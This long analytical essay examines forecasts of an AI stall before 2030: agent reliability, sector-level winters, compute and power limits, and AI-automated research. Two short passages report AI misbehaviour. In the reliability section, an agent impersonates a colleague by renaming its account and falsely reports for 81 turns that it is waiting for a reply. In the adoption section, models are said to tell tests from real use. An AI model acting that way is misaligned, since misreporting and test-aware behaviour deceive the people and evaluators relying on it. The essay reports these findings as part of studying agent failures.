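In January 2020 the BBC asked researchers whether AI was about to enter a winter. Few predicted a collapse. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described a general feeling of plateau, and Katja Hofmann of Microsoft thought the field was entering a new phase. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, said people were realizing that current techniques had limits.

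Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws the same month. By the end of the year, GPT-3 was writing passable essays, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Hofmann's new phase arrived, but it brought faster progress. The plateau may have been real for the famous systems of the 2010s, which mastered one game at a time, and researchers who judged by those systems had little reason to expect progress to speed up.

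Marcus made the argument at greater length in March 2022, in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He pointed out that scaling laws are observed patterns that could stop holding at any time. He also argued that larger models were becoming more fluent without becoming more trustworthy, and he recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, with large gains on most of the tasks people tested.

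Marcus was right on the narrower points. Language models kept inventing facts, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for submitting court cases made up by ChatGPT. The mathematical proofs of 2026 pair a language model with the rule-based checker Lean, which is close to the combination he recommended. But he was wrong to treat unreliability as a sign that progress was ending. He has since relied more on the financial argument that AI companies cannot earn back what they spend.

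In early 2023 the investor William Eden predicted an AI winter because he thought AI systems were unreliable, would not improve much and would not make enough money. Erich Grunewald doubted that a winter was coming and replied in March with *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, posted on the forum LessWrong. He put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, the only clear number among these forecasts, and defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI.

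Grunewald's forecast could still come true, but no such fall has happened since he wrote. According to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, corporate investment in AI had fallen by more than 40% between 2021 and 2023, mostly during a general downturn in technology. That drop was close to the threshold in his definition, yet ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released during those years. A fall in investment can therefore be a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

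The reports of late 2024 were based on better inside information than any earlier prediction. In November, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters each reported that leading developers were getting less than they had hoped from larger training runs. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of discovery. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall".

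The reporters were right about the method. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers less than five months later, because it was expensive to run and cheaper models did many tasks equally well. But AI kept improving. Within weeks of the reports, on December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics on which earlier models had managed 2%. Stanford HAI found that scores rose rapidly in 2025 across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, but cautioned that many of the tests were becoming less reliable.

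By autumn 2025 the doubts had moved to agents, and some commentators expected an "agent winter". Companies had promoted 2025 as the year of agents, GPT-5 had disappointed many users in August, and few businesses could show results. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October that agents did not yet work well enough to do an employee's job, partly because they lacked continual learning. He expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve, but he did not predict a winter.

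His own habits changed within three months. In January 2026 he wrote that he had done about 80% of his programming by hand in November but had left about 80% of it to agents in December. Benaich (2026) finds in *The State of AI Report 2026* that agents are doing valuable work in software and science. Benaich invests in AI companies, but the tests of computer work and the mathematical results of 2026 support his finding. The sceptics were more accurate about ordinary businesses, few of which were using agents regularly.

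The sceptics often noticed correctly which method was weakening. They went wrong when they assumed that nothing would replace it, or that trouble in one area of use meant trouble for the whole field. Their failures are only modest evidence about 2027 to 2029, because people can repeat a forecast every year until it comes true, and the last good method would look, beforehand, much like the ones that had successors.

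There was no stall in any of the eight years from 2019 to 2026. The simple rule used earlier for runs of successes gives a 75% chance (9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12) of three more such years, and so a 25% chance of at least one year of stall from 2027 to 2029. This starting estimate uses only the length of the run. The strong results of late 2026 are a reason to lower it for 2027. The rising cost of each further gain is a reason to lower it less for 2029, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, includes a stall among its scenarios for 2030.

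## The case that single sectors stall while AI as a whole advances

Much less has to go wrong for a winter in one sector than for a general stall. The best models can keep improving at most kinds of work while customers and investors give up on AI for, say, handling insurance claims. Stringham thinks investors and executives are wrong to place all of AI at one point on the "hype cycle", the research firm Gartner's curve of how expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse and partly recover. AI powers many different tools, and each is at its own stage.

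Five things can hold a single sector back: a need for far more reliability than a demonstration shows, slow or costly feedback on errors, regulation and legal liability, difficulty fitting a product into existing work, and prices that do not cover costs. Most of these only delay a product, but the delay becomes a sector winter if customers or investors stop paying before it ends.

### From a good demonstration to a reliable product

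A demonstration shows that a system can do a task, but a buyer needs it to succeed nearly every time. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a task has *n* steps that must all go right, it completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks, it needs about 99.99% per step, which means the developer must cut the error rate per step from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

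This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that one mistake does not make the next more likely, and that the agent never corrects itself. The last assumption does not hold for agents that check their own work. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would have to repair 99% of its errors, which has the same effect as cutting the model's error rate a hundredfold.

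Agents often miss evidence of their own mistakes. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for an address. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The study covers only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice a mistake and prevent a failure.

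Errors are not independent either. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two open models the same artificial task at two lengths. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. A long task of this kind is harder than the simple formula implies.

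In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested a simpler pattern, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. But in 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that ordinary success curves cannot distinguish these two patterns, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate.

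As a rough estimate, the constant rate still implies that an agent's time horizon at 99% success is about one sixty-ninth of its horizon at 50%, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to ten hours would take just over six doublings, or three and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months and two years if it doubles every four. A sector that needs 99% reliability could therefore disappoint its investors for years while every new model is better than the last, though agents would eventually reach that reliability if general progress continued.

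Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability more directly. They tested 15 models released over about two years on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose steeply from older to newer models, but overall reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points, according to Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

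Consistency was a particular weakness. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. One solves the same 70% of tasks on every attempt, so a company can safely use it for those. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so the company has to supervise it on all of them. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is now the success rate on one task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16.

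Their study covers two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. They also tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so agents may now fail much less often even though the reliability score has barely moved. Still, the results suggest that a sector cannot count on the next, more capable model to be more consistent as well.

Unreliability matters less when someone checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten can be a good assistant, but it is unacceptable if nobody looks at the result. Coding tools spread early because programmers reviewed what they produced. Narayanan's rule of thumb is that an agent can currently have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without supervision.

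### Slow feedback, and why better learning only partly helps

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because developers could not safely test cars that drove poorly on public roads at scale. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They add that much knowledge inside organizations is unwritten and that privacy rules limit what firms can share, so developers may have to repeat the cycle in each sector or even each firm.

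Proving that a system is reliable can take longer than making it reliable. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99.99% of the time, a company needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. A software company can run that many automated tests overnight, but a hospital department with 20 suitable cases a day would need about four years, and some patients' outcomes would not be clear until months later. If the developer replaces the underlying model during those years, at least part of the evidence no longer applies. So rapid progress in general models can make it harder to certify any one product.

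AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving has been slow because today's systems need so much data, and that could improve. This is a good answer about learning, but a system that learned quickly would still have to be shown to be safe. Governments license teenagers after a short test because they have a century of experience with human drivers, and nobody has a comparable record for a new model.

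### Liability, and the rest of the job

Regulation and liability also impose limits that better technology alone cannot remove. American regulators review medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Doctors who rely on bad advice from AI can face malpractice claims. A more accurate model makes such claims less likely but does not change who pays. If a professional must still sign off on every decision, a product sold as a replacement for that professional is in practice an assistant.

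Software has few such rules, but the work other than writing code still limits the gains from AI. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering software the team can take responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases.

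Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code made up perhaps a third of the job. If agents do that third eight times as fast and nothing else changes, each project takes 2/3 + 1/24, or about 71%, of the previous time, so the team can finish about 41% more projects. Even if agents wrote perfect code instantly, the team could finish only 50% more. Expert systems for medical diagnosis had the same limitation.

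Software also shows that limited gains need not cause a winter. A 30% increase in releases is valuable, and programmers kept using the tools. A vendor that had promised to replace the whole team would be in much more trouble, even with an equally good product.

### How a delay becomes a winter

Suppose an agent saves a company $10 of labor on each job and costs $1 to run, and each failure costs $500 to fix. At 99% success, failures cost an average of $5 per job, and the company gains $4. At 97%, they cost $15, and the company loses $6. The company could pay somebody $5 to check every job, which would restore most of the profit, but a person would then have to check the agent's work all day. Small differences in reliability can therefore determine whether a product line makes money.

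The vendor also has to survive until its product is good enough. A startup with two years of funding cannot wait three and a half years for its product to work as reliably as it did in the demonstration. If several such companies fail around the same time, investors may avoid the sector even though the models it depends on are still improving.

Some companies have already pulled back. Klarna, a payments company, relied heavily on AI to cut customer service costs. In 2025 its chief executive said the company had gone too far and would hire people so that customers could always reach a human. The same year, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. Cancellations on that scale would amount to a sector winter only if total spending on such products also fell, since companies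 could be starting even more new projects.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

*AI as Normal Technology* combines many of these limits in a general account of how technologies spread. Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, which produces new methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, but most of the benefit arrives only after organizations, habits and laws change. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption across the economy to take decades, as it did with electricity.

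They pointed out how few working hours involved generative AI. They also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Single sectors can stall even if AI progress does not slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. They predict that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep rising quickly. Their thesis concerns gradual adoption, so it does not directly predict sector winters, in which funding and expectations fall. But it gives a reason to expect some, because if adoption takes twenty years and investors expect it in three, many will sell early.

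According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and AI was spreading faster than the personal computer had. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, though, probably fewer than 10% of people used it. The most capable systems excelled at some hard tasks but failed at easier ones, and they had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results a weaker guide to how they behave after deployment. Careful buyers therefore have to run trials on their own work, which further delays adoption.

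The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious adopters when the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

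The two positions need not be as far apart as these figures. A doctor can ask a chatbot, without anyone's approval, whether she has missed something, but a hospital that wants software to choose treatments has to show that it works, deal with liability and fit it into the rest of the workflow. AI that gives advice can therefore spread quickly through a profession while products meant to replace its members lose money. The AI Futures Project is more convincing on AI that advises professionals, and Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing on AI meant to replace them.

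Narayanan restated the thesis at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, saying that it holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that build better successors. He said that the slowest stage, in which organizations rearrange their work, had not really started even in software. But in an interview that month, quoted in Kling (2026), *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he conceded that AI would eventually do any task that people can specify precisely enough. On this view, the remaining limits are how precisely people can specify tasks and which tasks they are willing to give to AI.

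### Whether better general models would thaw several sectors at once

The main objection to expecting sector winters to last is that better general models could end several of them at once. Progress in one sector used to do little for another, because an expert system for configuring computers was no help in diagnosing infections. Today the same model can draft contracts, answer customers and sort invoices. When its developer makes it more reliable, every product built on it can improve within days. Something like this has already happened in translation. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that language models made a translation application, once a specialized product, almost trivial to build.

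Whether other sectors follow depends on why their products fail. Suppose the model causes 80% of a product's failures, and the rest come from missing records, badly connected software and unclear instructions. A model with a tenth of the errors would cut total failures by 72%. If the model causes only 20% of the failures, the same improvement would cut total failures by 18%, and customers might hardly notice.

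Narayanan and Kapoor think the second situation is common. AI researchers' "bitter lesson" is that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The two authors accept this for research but say it has never been close to true for products. The systems that choose posts on social media use increasingly general models but still need roughly a million lines of other code. AI agents can now write much of that code, which weakens the example, but they can't as easily supply a missing patient record or decide who is liable for a mistake.

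Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the spring of 2026, agents still failed about a third of the ordinary computer tasks in OSWorld, which is too many for an unsupervised assistant.

A more informative test would follow several unrelated industries after the release of a better model. If they revived abandoned projects within months, with little new industry-specific work and fewer hours of human checking per job, the recovery would be real. If accuracy rose but people spent just as long checking, the model was not the main obstacle. A recovery would also have to appear in customer spending, since investors can become enthusiastic about several sectors at once even if none of the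 products work.

Winters in different sectors are most likely to end together in office work such as invoicing and routine customer service, where many products use the same few models and mistakes are usually cheap to fix. A winter there could be over in a year or two if general progress continues. A shared recovery is much less likely where a product needs its own machinery, years of safety evidence or a change in the law. If general models stopped improving, the office products waiting for better ones would all stall at once, and winters could begin in several sectors together.

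## Whether computing power can keep growing, and what happens if it slows

Every current way of improving AI needs compute. The supply of compute depends on chips, memory, electricity, how fast companies can build and, increasingly, whether nearby residents let them. All of these are still growing or holding up, but some of the current growth rates cannot last until 2030.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

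Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the compute in newly sold chips had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. The 3.3-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier measures the total compute of all existing AI chips since 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually fall toward that rate.

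An AI chip combines three scarce components: a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that hold the model's weights close by, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies. Memory and packaging were therefore the main limits on production. Packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later, and to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, so its yearly growth fell from about 2.6-fold to 1.9-fold. Computing power grew faster than packaging capacity because newer chips provide more of it per wafer.

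In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that chip factories could supply enough chips by 2030 for a single training run on 100 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Current growth would be more than enough to reach 100 million. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, when buyers added about 13 million H100 equivalents. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will reach roughly 850 million by the end of 2029, and a developer with an eighth of it would have about 100 million.

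But this requires the industry to sell almost 40 times as much compute in 2029 as in 2025. Chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so buyers would have to spend about 14 times as much on them. Whether this happens depends largely on money, although memory and packaging plants would also have to expand faster than they did in 2025.

### Why capacity to run agents grew faster

Chip sales understate how much AI agent work the world's chips can do. Capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Most of the difference comes from memory.

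Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot. A model first reads its input. The chips can process this text in parallel because all of it is already there, so their arithmetic speed determines how long this step takes. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the weights from memory again. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can move 576,000 gigabytes a second, so each fetch takes nearly a thousandth of a second, however fast the arithmetic is.

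One fetch of the weights can serve hundreds of users at once, but the chips must also fetch the results they have stored for each user's text (the "KV cache"), which users cannot share. An agent that has worked for an hour has built up a long record of commands and results, so memory limits agents more than it limits short chats. Worldwide, the speed at which AI chips can move data from memory grew faster than their computing power, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's newer measure of agent capacity also counts the links between chips.

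Software also reduces the computing power needed. An agent sends the same opening text to the model at every step, and a system that stores the results doesn't have to process that text again. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, allows this in its agent benchmark because real providers do it.

Even so, agents may remain expensive. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

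### Electricity and building time

The largest AI data center in early 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, enough for nearly 900,000 American homes. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Together these rates imply that compute per watt grows about 40% a year.

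Epoch AI judged in 2024 that electricity would probably be the first limit developers reached. It reported plans for single sites of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and estimated that a network of linked American sites could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass five gigawatts around the start of 2028 and 20 gigawatts before the end of 2029. All the AI chips in the world now draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. The single-site trend will almost certainly slow before 2030, and developers who want more power for one training run will have to spread the run over several sites.

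Getting a grid connection takes longer than building a data center. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically waited about five years between applying for a connection and starting to operate. A large data center can be built and running in under two years. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in 2024 with gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis. This only partly solves the problem, because by 2025 the makers of large turbines had orders booked years ahead.

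The short building time makes lists of planned sites hard to interpret. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2026, the record rises from 1.1 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. The record would then double about every ten months instead of every seven. This could be an early sign of a slowdown, or the list may be incomplete, since a company that wants a record site for late 2029 does not have to start building until early 2028.

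Chip and memory plants take longer to build than data centers, and new power plants can take longer still. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these lead times will slow the growth of computing power. They reasoned that larger projects take longer and that investors must commit to them before seeing how much money the previous generation of models can make.

### Local opposition

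Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers on November 3, 2026, and sided against the developers in 40 of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. One Wisconsin community will require voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down extra reviews of industrial projects.

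A 25-megawatt limit rules out anything close to a frontier site, since the one in New Carlisle has 44 times that capacity. But each vote binds only one community, and some of the Illinois measures were advisory. Developers can look in another county, state or country. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, for example, is supposed to reach 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028.

State governments could do more damage to these plans. According to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), Texas, where OpenAI has its large Abilene site, elected Gina Hinojosa governor and James Talarico senator. Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption that costs the state a projected $3.3 billion. In Ohio, 71% of people in an October poll favored a temporary ban on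 new data centers.

These votes will probably cause delays and push sites toward places with fewer neighbors or weaker rules, but they can't be converted into a gigawatt limit for 2030. If several large states passed moratoriums in 2027, however, the moratoriums would affect the sites that developers need for the models of 2029.

### How much training compute could grow by 2030

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it could estimate was for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that this growth depended mainly on larger machines, the biggest of which now contain more than 100,000 chips.

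Taking all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's training run. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach that size in the spring of 2029.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, more cautiously projected that the largest runs could use about 125 times as much compute by 2030. Three years of fivefold annual growth would produce that increase. Over the five years from 2025, it requires growth of only 2.6-fold a year, almost exactly the current growth rate of chip sales. The projection therefore fits comfortably within the physical limits, but it is compatible with a marked slowdown in the growth of compute.

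Leading developers' computing power has so far grown faster than chip sales because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Because the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

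Leading AI companies' compute can't keep growing faster than the world's total for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to grow fourfold a year would then require more than doubling capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

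A slowdown of this kind would be gradual. Suppose the world's stock of compute has tripled in the past year, so two-thirds of it is less than a year old, and buyers then hold their spending flat. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold in the next year and 1.6-fold in the year after.

### A model of compute and time horizons

How much would slower growth in compute matter for what AI can do? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer the most explicit answer. Their model has five variables:

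- *Y* is the time horizon at 50% success, in minutes.
- *C* is the compute used for training.
- *E* is the compute used for experiments, in which researchers try out new methods.
- *A* is the state of algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on training compute. If better methods make each operation twice as useful, *A* doubles.
- *t* is time in years.

It starts from two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

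d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where β and λ are greater than zero

In the first, the time horizon is some smooth function *F* of effective compute alone, which is the product of algorithms and training compute. The second comes from the economics of innovation. Algorithms improve faster when researchers run more experiments, and λ measures how much faster. They also become harder to improve as the easy ideas run out, and a larger β makes this happen sooner.

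To get from these equations to a forecast, divide the second by *A*. The growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If algorithms run ahead of experiments, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and progress slows; if they fall behind, it speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where the two keep pace:

growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months when compute is growing as fast as it has been. Next, the first equation gives

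growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the two results combine into one:

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The remaining question is whether γ stays the same as models get larger. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates, which is possible in this model only if γ was constant over that range. *F* must then be a power law, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's growth rate also halves.

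If growth in research compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the time horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 12. The time horizon would then roughly double each year instead of rising 3.3-fold. This calculation uses continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. The rates are 1.61 for fivefold growth and 0.92 for 2.5-fold growth, so the new doubling time is 7 × 1.61/0.92, or about 12 months.

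### The test and the forecast

If γ is constant, then among models that share algorithms and differ only in compute, a graph of time horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each available in several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

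The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little for its size. Correcting for this raised the fit to 95%. On this evidence γ is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon a little less than three times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, and it is fairly weak because it covers two families of models that were far behind the frontier by 2026, and because a constant γ would also be consistent with other theories. The same figures imply that algorithmic progress was equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, with an uncertainty range of about twofold to 37-fold.

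The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In those plans, compute keeps growing at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing fast.

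If the flattening in the test was real and returns to compute are falling, AI would reach 50% success on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

### How the model fared in 2026

At first, progress sped up instead of slowing. By 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every seven, although growth in chip sales had slowed to 2.5-fold a year. The model is about research compute at leading developers, which grew faster than worldwide chip sales, so these figures do not refute it.

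Compute at the leading companies grew fast enough to explain why AI progress did not slow along with chip sales, but not fast enough to explain why it sped up. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues collected for OpenAI, research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. For time horizons to double every four months, research compute would have had to grow about eightfold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew fourfold, and its research compute grew more slowly because serving customers took about half of the total in 2025 and less in 2024. If the research share fell from 70% to 50%, research compute grew less than threefold. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, which buys roughly fivefold growth in compute after allowing for better chips.

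The model also assumes that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. This leaves out research labor, and with it the possibility that AI systems could speed up research by doing more of the work themselves. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as an input. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

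By their figures, with compute growing fourfold a year, research labor would have to grow about 75-fold a year to produce a doubling every four months. No company hires at that rate. AI agents now do part of the work, so labor may have grown much faster than staff numbers, but agents would have to contribute a great deal to increase it 75-fold in one year.

A better explanation may be that the model measures compute only as arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, the AI spends much of the work writing out attempts, and memory limits this just as it limits agents. In Epoch AI's figures, capacity for agents grew about 1.8 times as much in a year as raw compute did. If all of OpenAI's research had benefited that much, its fourfold growth in compute would have been worth about sevenfold, close to what the model requires. The true gain must have been smaller, since only part of research consists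 of generating text. New training methods probably account for much of the rest. In the second equation, algorithms improve smoothly as experiments accumulate, but reasoning models brought a sudden jump, which was largest on verifiable tasks like the programming problems that dominate measurements of time horizons.

The 2026 results are evidence against strict proportionality, but they don't show that compute has stopped mattering. Developers were still adding it rapidly, so 2026 was not a test of what happens when they slow down. If the same slowdown in compute growth, from fivefold to 2.5-fold, is applied to the faster pace, the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven. Progress would then return to its 2019 to 2025 trend, which few people considered slow at the time.

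In this model, progress would slow but not stall even if spending stopped growing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year over the long run. If research compute grew only at that rate, instead of fourfold a year, time horizons would double about every fourteen months rather than every four, which is still growth of about 80% a year. Falling returns to compute would make the slowdown worse.

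Compute alone would probably cause a stall before 2030 only if the supply of new chips failed outright. That could happen, because a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of them, and a war or a severe earthquake could stop its factories for a year or more. Developers could still use the chips they already own or rent to look for better methods.

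## Whether AI research done by AI speeds up progress, and proposals to slow it

Slower growth in chip sales did not slow AI progress in 2026, and one possible reason is that AI systems now do part of the research themselves. If so, a stall before 2030 is less likely. Before 2026, experts disagreed about how much AI would speed up research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which describes a workshop the Georgetown research center held in July 2025, reports that some observers expected AI research to become fully automated and much faster, while others saw the new tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

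### The feedback loop

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the process into three stages. Better models supply more research labor, since they can write code, run experiments and analyze the results. More labor increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute. More effort produces better models, which supply still more labor.

Whether progress then accelerates on its own depends on how much of a gain survives a full trip around the loop. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, after one trip, to a further improvement of *r*%. The total is then

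1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

At *r* = 0.5, the gains shrink with each round of the loop and add up to twice the original gain. If *r* is greater than 1, every gain leads to a larger one, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed amount of compute. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

The feedback loop between better models and faster research can weaken at any stage. Models may score higher on benchmarks without becoming much more useful to researchers, who have to choose which ideas to test as well as write the code. In software teams, an eightfold increase in code has led to only 30% more releases. Good ideas may also become harder to find, so the same effort improves the models less.

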